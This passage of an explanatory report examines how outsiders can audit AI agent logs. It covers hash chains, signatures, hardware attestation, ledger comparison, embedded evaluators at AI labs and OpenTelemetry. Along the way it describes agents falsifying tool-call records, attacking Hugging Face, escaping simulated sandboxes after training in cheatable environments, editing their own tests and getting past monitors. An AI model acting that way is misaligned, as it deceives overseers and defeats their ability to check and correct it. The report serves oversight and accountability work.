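Sharif's draft recommends a closing entry that gives the number of entries and a digest of the whole session. This entry can't be mandatory because agents can crash before writing it, so a log that someone has cut short looks like the log of a crashed session. The draft therefore also recommends keeping the closing digests in a separate append-only system, preferably controlled by someone other than the agent's operator. This is the draft's most important recommendation for an auditor. Overhead is no reason to skip the chain itself, since Sharif puts it at about 2 milliseconds per entry, including a signature.

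Two of the draft's privacy rules make auditing harder. One allows the log to contain only digests of inputs and outputs, not the text itself. The log of S2 would then show that the agent ran a command but not which one. The auditor would have to get the full text from another system, and could then use the digest to verify it. Digests protect privacy less than Sharif suggests, because anyone can compute the digests of likely values and compare them. For example, a sample entry in the draft gives the digest of an input as 9f86d081884c7d65…, which is the SHA-256 digest of the word "test".

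The other rule lets a company replace an entry that contains personal data with a "tombstone". The tombstone holds the deleted entry's digest, so that checking software can accept the break in the chain. Someone could misuse this rule to remove entry 3, citing privacy. The auditor would still see that the company had deleted a tool call, and when, and could ask about it.

The draft is one person's proposal, and the IETF's website listed Sharif's first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission. The current version expires in February 2027.

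### Signatures and public logs

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps one secret, and anyone can use the other to check that the holder of the secret key signed the exact content being checked. Signatures are optional in Sharif's draft, and by default the agent signs with its own key. A harness with access to that key can sign a false entry, or rewrite the whole chain and sign it again.

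For agents with a more strongly verified identity, the draft says a separate component should write the entries and sign them with its own key. This could be a gateway server that the agent's traffic has to pass through. Sharif argues that such a component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. That is plausible if an outside firm runs the gateway, but less so if the same company runs both the gateway and the agent.

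A public append-only log, or transparency log, solves the problem of who keeps the final digest by giving it to everyone. The operator combines the digests of all entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one digest covers the whole log. To prove that an entry is among a million others, the operator supplies only about 20 digests. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. Software publishers routinely use such logs. For example, PyPI's page for a package described below lists its two files' entry numbers in the public log of Sigstore, a signing project, and both numbers are above 1.8 billion.

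The company could have published the digest e8b4 on Wednesday without revealing anything else about S2, and nobody could then have altered or shortened the log unnoticed. Another draft submitted to the IETF gives this job to an "evidence custodian", which is independent of the agent's operator, keeps the log and issues a receipt for each record. Birkholz and colleagues also designed their signed conversation records to work with logs of this kind. But if the company had never published a digest for S2, the public log would have shown no gap.

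### Evidence from hardware

Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an area designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. The chip computes a digest of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that the owner can't extract. An outsider can then check which software ran without taking the company's word for it.

TRACE, an open specification, uses this to produce signed records of agent runs. OPAQUE, a company that sells this kind of computing, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE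 Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). The table follows the sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026), a preview that may still change.

| Part of the record | What it contains | What it could tell the auditor about S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Type of chip and a digest of the loaded software | Whether the harness was the expected one |
| Model | Name, version and a digest of the weights | Which model ran |
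| Policy | Digest of the rules, and whether the software enforced them | Which rules applied on Wednesday |
| Tool transcript | A digest and the number of calls | Whether the transcript the company hands over is the original |
| Transparency | An address in a public append-only registry | Where to check that the company registered the record |

The sample record is for a Claude model. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so a customer's chip could not have computed the record's digest of them, and Anthropic would have to supply it.

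A TRACE record ties a transcript to the software that produced it, but if that software leaves things out, the chip will sign the incomplete transcript. TRACE's reference software sits where agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, so it might miss a command that an agent runs by another route. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OPAQUE's chief executive said that widespread use of TRACE would make it possible to limit agents' actions and to prove afterwards what the agents had done, but these gaps mean the claim about proof goes too far. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) also notes that TRACE doesn't show that a decision was correct, safe or lawful, and that it records no chain of thought.

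*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, 2026) describes a similar risk in its system, which uses the same kind of hardware to prove that a particular safety filter ran before an agent replied. A malicious developer could find inputs that fool the filter, and the proof would still be valid.

There are also reasons to doubt the hardware. Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing’s Inconvenient Truth* (2026), by a practitioner who supports the technology, describes a growing record of vulnerabilities and a checking infrastructure that doesn't work at scale.

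### Sealed records can be false

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a hash chain detects a false log written by the harness itself. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and made the harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in another 14. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Harnesses also lose information by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects them and prompts the model to send one, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Its logs lacked such replies in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though every log looked complete.

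Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered originals. Another caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. A human panel caught 37%.

Dai and colleagues succeeded with a second log, which they call a ledger. A separate program recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the harness started and every file it changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's own log. It classed items found only in the ledger as omissions and items found only in the harness's log as inventions or alterations. On runs with a new model, using rules fixed in advance, the script detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false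 alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The script performed less well on an earlier set, where it detected 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 unaltered records. Dai and colleagues then added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves, which reduced the false alarms to one. No run lasted more than seven minutes, so the false-alarm rate for long sessions is unknown. The comparison also needed a separate rule of 15 to 26 lines for each of the five log formats. A shared format would need only one rule, which would modestly help anyone checking agents from several developers.

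None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### What a claim must fix before anyone checks it

An auditor usually has to check a claim about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argue that nobody can check such a claim until it fixes four things:

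1. the policy and its version
2. the actions and the period it covers
3. the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
4. the rule for deciding

The rewritten email claim concerns an invented firm and covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. The policy requires a grant for each email, which is a permission from the firm's authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The records are the agent's log, the server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of grants at once. Companies may find these limits uncomfortable, but it is better to discover them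 before the audit.

There are three possible verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies | The firm's emails |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Evidence shows that the records captured every action covered, and every action met the policy | Would require matching every delivery in March to a valid grant |
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one action violated the policy | The agent emailed a press address after a user clicked "confirm" in its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant |
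| Undecidable | Anything else, and the auditor names the missing record | The server's log for one hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage |

Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with valid grants. Now suppose it also sends a third without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict on whether every email had a valid grant. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this argument, all familiar from ordinary auditing but harder to meet with agents.

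**Coverage** requires evidence that rules out unrecorded violations, such as a log of deliveries that the agent doesn't write. Without such evidence, any version of events that fits the records would still fit them if a violation were added, so no sound rule could return "supported".

**Authorization.** A record kept independently of the agent must show that a person approved each action, including the details that matter, such as the recipient. If only the agent records approvals, it could record one that nobody gave. If the independent record omits the recipient, it can't show whether the person approved that recipient.

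Signatures and hash chains can reveal changes to logged entries, but they can't prove that the log is complete. If an agent fails to log an email, the signed entries don't change and the log still passes its checks. An outside copy of the final digest doesn't reveal the omission either, because the digest covers only the entries the company submitted.

Contradicting a claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a company could meet them all and still fall short, for instance if its agent could bypass the gateway.

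### How far the assumptions hold

These proofs assume that the agent and its team may omit actions from the records but never invent them. That is false in practice, as the falsified tool-call records in the OpenAI incident showed. The proofs that the records cannot support a claim still hold, because allowing invented actions only adds to the possible versions of events. Findings that the records contradict a claim become less secure. In the press email case, for example, the finding that the agent sent the email rests partly on the agent's own log, which could contain invented actions.

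Zhao and colleagues also assume that the independent records are accurate and outside the agent team's control. In their example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server, which protects against a faulty agent or a careless team but not against a dishonest firm. Dai and colleagues found a partial remedy in the model provider's own copies of model calls. The provider had stored all 708 calls from one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. An auditor of one of the provider's customers could use such copies, but an auditor of OpenAI or Anthropic could not treat them as independent, because the provider would be the company under audit.

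A third assumption is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. This seems unreliable for coding agents, which often run on a developer's own computer and may be able to use accounts already signed in there. Requiring a separate device for approvals would make the assumption safer.

Nobody has tested the method on real agents, and the email case is invented. Zhao and colleagues say a proper test would involve planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting the wrong verdicts.

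### Two claims with numbers

Suppose the company in the example says that its agent logged every release in November. To make this checkable, the auditor and the company agree on the following:

- **Policy:** every release must have an entry in the agent's log with the package's digest.
- **Scope:** everything the agent published on one package registry between 1 and 30 November.
- **Records:** the registry's list of releases, written by the registry's operator, and the agent's log, written by the harness.
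- **Rule:** match the two lists by digest, in both directions.

The registry lists 40 releases and the log has 38, all of which match the registry. Two releases have no log entry, which contradicts the claim, however good the log's signatures are. This conclusion holds only if the agent is the sole user of its publishing account, since otherwise a person might have made the two releases. The company must also have handed over the whole log. If it had lost a day's entries, the entries for those two releases might have been among them, and the claim would be undecidable.

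Even if both lists had 40 entries, the auditor would have to match them one by one, because a missing entry and an invented one would leave the total unchanged. A full match would support the claim only for this registry.

The second claim is that the log contains every network connection the agent made. A gateway recorded 20,000 connections. The auditor picks 100 of them at random and finds them all in the agent's log. If 3% of the connections were missing from the log, the chance of picking 100 that were all present would be 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% are missing, but that could still mean about 600 missing connections.

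When nothing is missing from a sample, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the share of connections missing from the log. A sample of 1,000 would lower the limit to about 60 connections. If only one connection were missing, a sample of 100 would have a 0.5% chance of including it, and the auditor would have to check 19,000 to have a 95% chance. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect careless logging, but it is unlikely to catch a single deliberate deletion.

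Zhao and colleagues do not consider sampling, and under their definition the second claim would remain undecidable because nobody has shown that the log is complete. If both systems recorded the same identifier for each connection, a script could compare all 20,000 in seconds. Sampling is useful when a person has to judge each match. The sample has to come from the gateway's record, because a sample from the agent's log could not reveal connections missing from that log.

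### What no record proves

A complete and unaltered chain of thought proves only that the model wrote that text. In the UK AISI incident, the transcripts showed Mythos 5 arguing that its target was simulated, but the model often judged otherwise when researchers asked it directly. Dai and colleagues similarly note that a second writer in their ledger can confirm that the agent said something, but not that the statement was true.

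A record also can't show that an approver understood what they approved. The company could log how long the maintainer had Monday's commit open. Ten seconds would be suspicious for a long change, but ten minutes might only mean that the maintainer had left their desk. Asking for a separate approval of every action could make things worse, since people who see hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them.

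Records cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorder, but a company can make such actions harder by removing routes that avoid the recorders. In the runs with 84 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues gave each run a network whose only exit was the recording program, and no outside connection succeeded. An auditor should ask to see a test like this as well as the network settings, because Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests were also supposed to have no internet access.

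## Sharing records with auditors and rival developers

Outsiders can use even a complete, unaltered log only if the company lets them see it. In 2026, several of the largest AI companies gave outside assessors more access. The terms of access and what the public learns differ in each case.

### Assessors and their terms

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. All four also supplied the same kinds of non-public information, such as what their models could do and how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. None of the four could veto the public report, though each saw a draft a week before the planned publication date.

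A company could also leave before approving those facts without METR announcing its departure, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

The newer arrangements place assessors inside a single company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

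| Assessor | Scope | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at four companies | Internal models with raw chains of thought, plus information about each company's use of AI | A report the companies can't veto, but they approve the non-public facts in it |
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | Its findings, but Anthropic can redact preset categories of information and decides what falls into them |
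| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, covering training, testing and internal use | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, raw chains of thought and many earlier transcripts | A report on released models only; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
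| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging a training run | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's terms at OpenAI are the most promising for anyone working with trajectories. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Within agreed limits, METR will set its own priorities and refine its own searches of the transcripts and monitoring records. In the summer's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI selected the first transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the activity. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment of its monitors, a type of study METR proposed in October.

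Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will see at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under these terms, Transluce couldn't have told the public about roughly 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents ran on an unreleased model.

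OpenAI also limits what assessors can learn from its staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If someone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

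Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says the programme is much narrower. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

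Assessors have started to standardise how they describe the terms they work under. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Standard descriptions help readers compare assessments even when the underlying records stay private.

### What Anthropic redacted

In its largest published test of embedded access, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. About two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), included training metrics, computing use, internal models' benchmark scores and forecasts for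 a future model. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

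*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's view that the redactions make readers rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public benchmark analysis can't replace the missing evidence. Its main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable assumptions give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these fit the data about equally well. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might have read it differently.

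Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check as a result. He argued that the details have commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. This is a serious reason, especially for anyone who worries about the pace of AI development, but outsiders need those same details to judge that pace.

The public still learned something from METR's private access that it could not have found out alone. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The confidential version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

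A shared format for agent records would have made little difference to this assessment. The evidence was mostly metrics and interviews, and METR could not publish it because Anthropic refused.

### Why developers withhold trajectories

Sharing trajectories raises some of the same commercial concerns, as well as others. Four reasons for withholding them come up repeatedly, and each is harder to address when the trajectories include raw chains of thought.

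An agent's log can contain personal data from any email or document the agent opened. A script can remove many names and phone numbers from tool results, where they have predictable forms. It is less likely to detect a remark in the chain of thought about "the customer who has just come out of hospital".

Customers' secrets raise a similar problem, but the developer doesn't own them and may have promised not to share them. If an agent has reasoned for several pages about how a company's pricing software works, deleting the code from the record won't protect the secret.

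Transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attacks. The model's reasoning often explains why an attack works and which alternatives failed, so it could teach a reader more than the commands alone. It may also show how the model got past a monitor. Investigators need this information as much as attackers do.

The last reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A trajectory is good training material because it shows a problem, the steps taken and the result, and a raw chain of thought adds the working that the final answer leaves out. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model. With a technique that made it reason for longer, the open model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. It already had much of the ability it needed, so the result may not carry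 over to long agent tasks. Still, a developer could reasonably worry about publishing even a small sample of raw transcripts.

Distillation is a strong reason not to publish raw chains of thought or give them to a rival, but a weak reason to keep them from an assessor who reads them on the company's own computers. The companies seem to agree, since METR and Transluce both negotiated access. The remaining risk is a leak. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

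### Ways to share less than everything

A company that won't hand over full trajectories still has several options.

| Method | What the outsider gets | Main weakness | What a shared format adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked redactions | The original with labelled gaps | The gap may contain the decisive part | Standard labels for the reason and size of each gap |
| Summary with a digest of the original | A short account tied to one exact file | The summary may mislead | One way to compute the digest |
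| Auditor's query on the company's machines | Totals or matching entries | The company controls which records the query searches | One query that works at every company |
| Incident report with fixed core fields | The same basic facts about every incident | It covers only what the company noticed and reported | The core fields and their meanings |

Marked redactions are more credible when someone independent has seen the redacted material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and the review discusses the redactions in the public version.

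Queries are the only practical choice for very large collections, such as the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after its hacking incidents. Companies already publish totals from private sessions when they choose to. Anthropic, for example, has published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, using a method meant to protect their privacy. An auditor would want to choose the questions, but a very narrow query can expose a single person, so a company might refuse to release any total below, say, ten. That rule would make sense for a study of how people use AI, but it would hide a single session like S2.

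The best method also depends on the assessor's goal. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. A fixed list of records and a few agreed queries might be enough for that. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that companies' claims are still too vague to check this way and that outsiders should concentrate on producing new evidence. An assessor looking for new evidence can't list every query in advance, so they would need to browse the raw records.

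### A partial copy of session S2

Suppose the company in the example refuses to give the auditor the full trajectory of S2, because the user's request mentions a customer and the company doesn't release raw reasoning. It could provide a partial copy:

| Part of S2 | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|
| The user's request | "Withheld: customer information", with a digest |
| The agent's reasoning before the release | A one-sentence summary, with a digest of the raw text |
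| The "release" skill, version b71c | Full text |
| The command `publish --no-install-check` | Full text |
| The result, "Published." | Full text |

The auditor can still connect the faulty package to the edited skill, but the summary may leave out something important. For example, "The agent followed the release instructions" would be true even if the raw text showed that the agent had identified the missing check as a concern and gone ahead. The digest can't reveal this omission. But if the auditor later gets permission to read the raw text at the company's office, they can use the digest to check whether it is the same text the company summarised.

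The company should add a random value to each withheld passage before computing its digest, so that nobody can guess a short passage and confirm the guess. It should also give the digests to an outside party before any dispute begins.

The auditor doesn't have to read every original, but a random sample would probably miss a single misleading summary or deleted log entry. The auditor should therefore always ask for the originals of the sessions closest to the incident.

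### Exchange between rival developers

An assessor who works with several companies can compare their records without showing any company another's secrets, and a shared format would save the most work here. METR could write one search for agents that edit their own tests and run it on every company's records. Differences in the results would then be less likely to come from differences in how each search was written. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has made the related point that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare. But METR tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies in the Frontier Risk Report, so better tools might not lead to published rankings.

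Direct exchange between developers is harder because they are competitors. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that companies have tried to share evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. Their researchers learn about each other's work mainly from public papers and reports, which usually lack the detail needed to copy a safety method.

In the best-known direct exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results that August. The companies shared access to their models but not their logs. Each company read transcripts from its own tests, so a common format would have saved little work at that stage. It would have helped with the follow-up, for instance if Anthropic had wanted to examine every run in which one of OpenAI's tests made Claude misbehave.

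A more productive exchange happened through publication in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found its first three incidents. Anthropic then built simulated scenarios that drew on the OpenAI and UK AISI incidents, and tested them on a model it had deliberately trained in 80 environments that allowed cheating. That model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. If Anthropic had had the original trajectories in a format its harness could load, it could have started from the actual sequence of events and skipped some of the reconstruction. But OpenAI would have had to remove the attack details first, which might have ruined the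 test.

Incident reports are probably the easiest records for rivals to exchange. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Anthropic's four incidents all occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. The site had already reported three breaches at three labs involving one vendor. If every report had been required to name the supplier of the test environment, other developers could have checked their own tests from that supplier straight away. Reports should also specify whether their totals count runs, agents or actions, because UK AISI and Anthropic published different totals for the same incident. Developers could provide both details without sharing a raw chain of thought.

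Fixed fields don't ensure that companies look for incidents. METR has acknowledged that disclosure could give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur. One of METR's suggestions is to share sensitive material only with governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary.

### The problem of goodwill

All these assessors depend on an invitation. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for financial auditors.

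METR acknowledges that the need for good relationships influenced the design of the Frontier Risk Report, including the option to leave silently, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commented under the report that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

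METR replies that it stands by its conclusions and that it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. It has also published findings that a company might not welcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

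Cotra's answer is to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. This would help a great deal, but only if the company permits it, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how much a company can withhold. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the full report from Anthropic. With a subpoena, access to at least that document would not depend on the company's goodwill.

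Auditors' funding is a separate concern. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it received free tokens, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. But Anthropic is paying Accenture, even though under Anthropic's own criteria evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they assess. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says nobody has yet settled how to fund such work or what evaluators should be allowed to see. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal for government support by 15 December.

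Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. The daily work is similar, but the evaluators have less power, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges is right about that difference. Invited evaluators can still be useful, though, and have already found things that the public didn't know.

A shared format could slightly reduce the dependence by making assessors easier to replace. If METR's searches ran on records in a common format, a second assessor or a government with legal powers could repeat them without first learning the company's private tools.

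## Voluntary adoption: the case of OpenTelemetry

A second assessor could reuse METR's searches only if developers adopted a common format, and no law requires them to. OpenTelemetry is probably the best example of a record format that spread without a legal requirement. Engineers from more than 2,800 companies, many of them competitors, have contributed to it. Its conventions for generative AI are less encouraging, because they still have no stable version.

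### Two rival projects

To monitor their software, companies used to install a library from the vendor of their monitoring tool. Each vendor had its own data format and maintained its own libraries. Customers who wanted to switch vendors had to replace the old library in their code with a new one, according to OpenTelemetry's history of the project.

Two open-source projects tried to fix this. Ben Sigelman of the monitoring company Lightstep started OpenTracing, and Google founded OpenCensus, which Microsoft and the monitoring company Dynatrace later joined. The two did much the same job, and their supporters often sniped at each other on Twitter, according to The Register's *Team OpenCensus or OpenTracing?* (2019). In *A Brief History of OpenTelemetry So Far* (2019), Sigelman and Morgan McLean, the product manager for OpenCensus, agreed that the biggest problem with either project was "the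 fact that there were two of them".

The projects announced their merger in March 2019, according to DevClass. In May the combined project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure software. Its first committees had members from Google, Lightstep, Microsoft and Uber. The leaders decided not to design the combined project from scratch. They promised to move users of both old projects to the new one and to provide "bridges", software that lets code written for either old project work with the new one.

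The move took years. The leaders had planned to freeze both old projects by the end of 2019, but OpenTracing was formally archived only in January 2022 and OpenCensus only in July 2023. By the time OpenCensus closed, OpenTelemetry had matched its features in seven programming languages, according to OpenTelemetry's *Sunsetting OpenCensus*. Today's trajectory formats overlap similarly, and merging them would probably also require converters and prolonged support for the old formats.

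### Why vendors could join

OpenTelemetry separates three things that a vendor's library used to combine:

- **The interface** is the set of commands that programmers write into their code, for example to start timing an operation.
- **The transport** is the protocol that carries the data from the software to whatever stores it.
- **The naming rules**, called semantic conventions, set the name and meaning of each field, so that two programs describe a web request in the same way.

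Suppose an online shop wants to time its payments. Its code calls the interface whenever a customer pays. OpenTelemetry's software turns the call into a span with standard field names and sends it to a Collector, a separate program that forwards the span to monitoring company A. If the shop later switches to company B, it changes the Collector's settings but not the payment code. It may still have to rebuild the dashboards and alerts it had set up at company A.

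Vendors could accept the standard because of those dashboards. OpenTelemetry generates and moves the data, while vendors provide the storage, search, alerts and analysis, as Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026) describes. In CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026), Michele Mancioppi of the monitoring company Dash0 says that vendors used to compete on who had the best data and now compete on what they can do with data that everyone has. Many vendors also package their own versions of OpenTelemetry, so they haven't entirely given up the collection software.

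The separation also lets each part mature at its own speed, so OpenTelemetry can rename a field for AI models without changing the transport. Its *Specification Status Summary* lists the stages a component can go through, from draft to experimental to stable. The drawback is that teams that share a transport can seem to agree more than they do. As Wang points out, two teams can produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a call to a model means.

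### How widely companies use it

CNCF accepted OpenTelemetry in 2019, moved it to the incubating stage in 2021 and graduated it on 21 May 2026. Graduation, the foundation's highest maturity level, requires production use, stable programming interfaces, an independent security audit and a review by the foundation's technical committee. By then the project had had more than 12,000 contributors and was the second most active of over 240 CNCF projects, after Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers.

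CNCF also reports 1.36 billion downloads of the JavaScript interface package in twelve months. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Year-to-year changes are more informative. The contributor figures below come from CNCF (2026) and from OpenTelemetry's *Announcing the 2026 Governance Committee Election Results* (2026). The last two rows come from a survey of more than 500 IT decision-makers, reported in Elastic's *2026 observability trends*.

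| Measure | A year earlier | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| People who contributed during the year (2025) | 1,301 | 1,756 |
| Contributors eligible to vote (October 2026) | 702 | 836 |
| Organisations using OpenTelemetry in production | 6% | 11% |
| Use of versions packaged by vendors | 44% | 60% |

The 11% looks low beside Grafana Labs (2026), where 57% of respondents used OpenTelemetry for metrics, 50% for traces and 48% for logs. But Grafana Labs recruited its 1,363 respondents through online outreach and industry events, which probably attract people who already like such tools. Elastic surveyed decision-makers and counted production use (11%) separately from experiments (another 36%). Both companies sell monitoring products that work with OpenTelemetry. It seems that use is growing quickly and that many organisations were still trying it out seven years after the merger.

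### Who gained, and whether auditors would

Customers gained the freedom to change vendors. In the Grafana Labs survey, 37% gave that freedom as a top reason for adopting OpenTelemetry, while 41% cited ease of adoption. Customers also seem to care more about the standard once they depend on it. Among organisations that use it in production, 89% told Elastic that a vendor's compliance was critical or very important, compared with 37% of those still evaluating it.

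Vendors gained by sharing the work of collecting data. Every new web framework or database needs code to record what it does, and each vendor used to write that code itself. Datadog's *The Future of Tracing Is Open* reports that the company, one of the larger vendors, contributed its own tracing libraries to the merged project. Small vendors probably gained more than large ones, because large vendors' private libraries had made it harder for their customers to leave. But a large vendor that refused to support the standard would have risked losing those customers anyway.

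Some of these gains also apply to agent logs. A company that uses coding agents from several suppliers would like to monitor them all in one tool, and Anthropic's beta for sending traces to customers' own tools helps with this. A monitoring vendor would rather read one format than write a converter for every harness. If the company in the example had bought its coding agent, it could have asked the supplier for standard logs and switched to another supplier if it refused.

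An outside auditor has no such influence. METR doesn't buy agents from the developers it assesses, so it can't switch to a rival with better logs. The developer would pay to record and store the extra information, the auditor would get most of the benefit, and the records might show that the developer was at fault. Customers also lack this influence over agents that a developer runs internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, so no customer could have asked for their logs.

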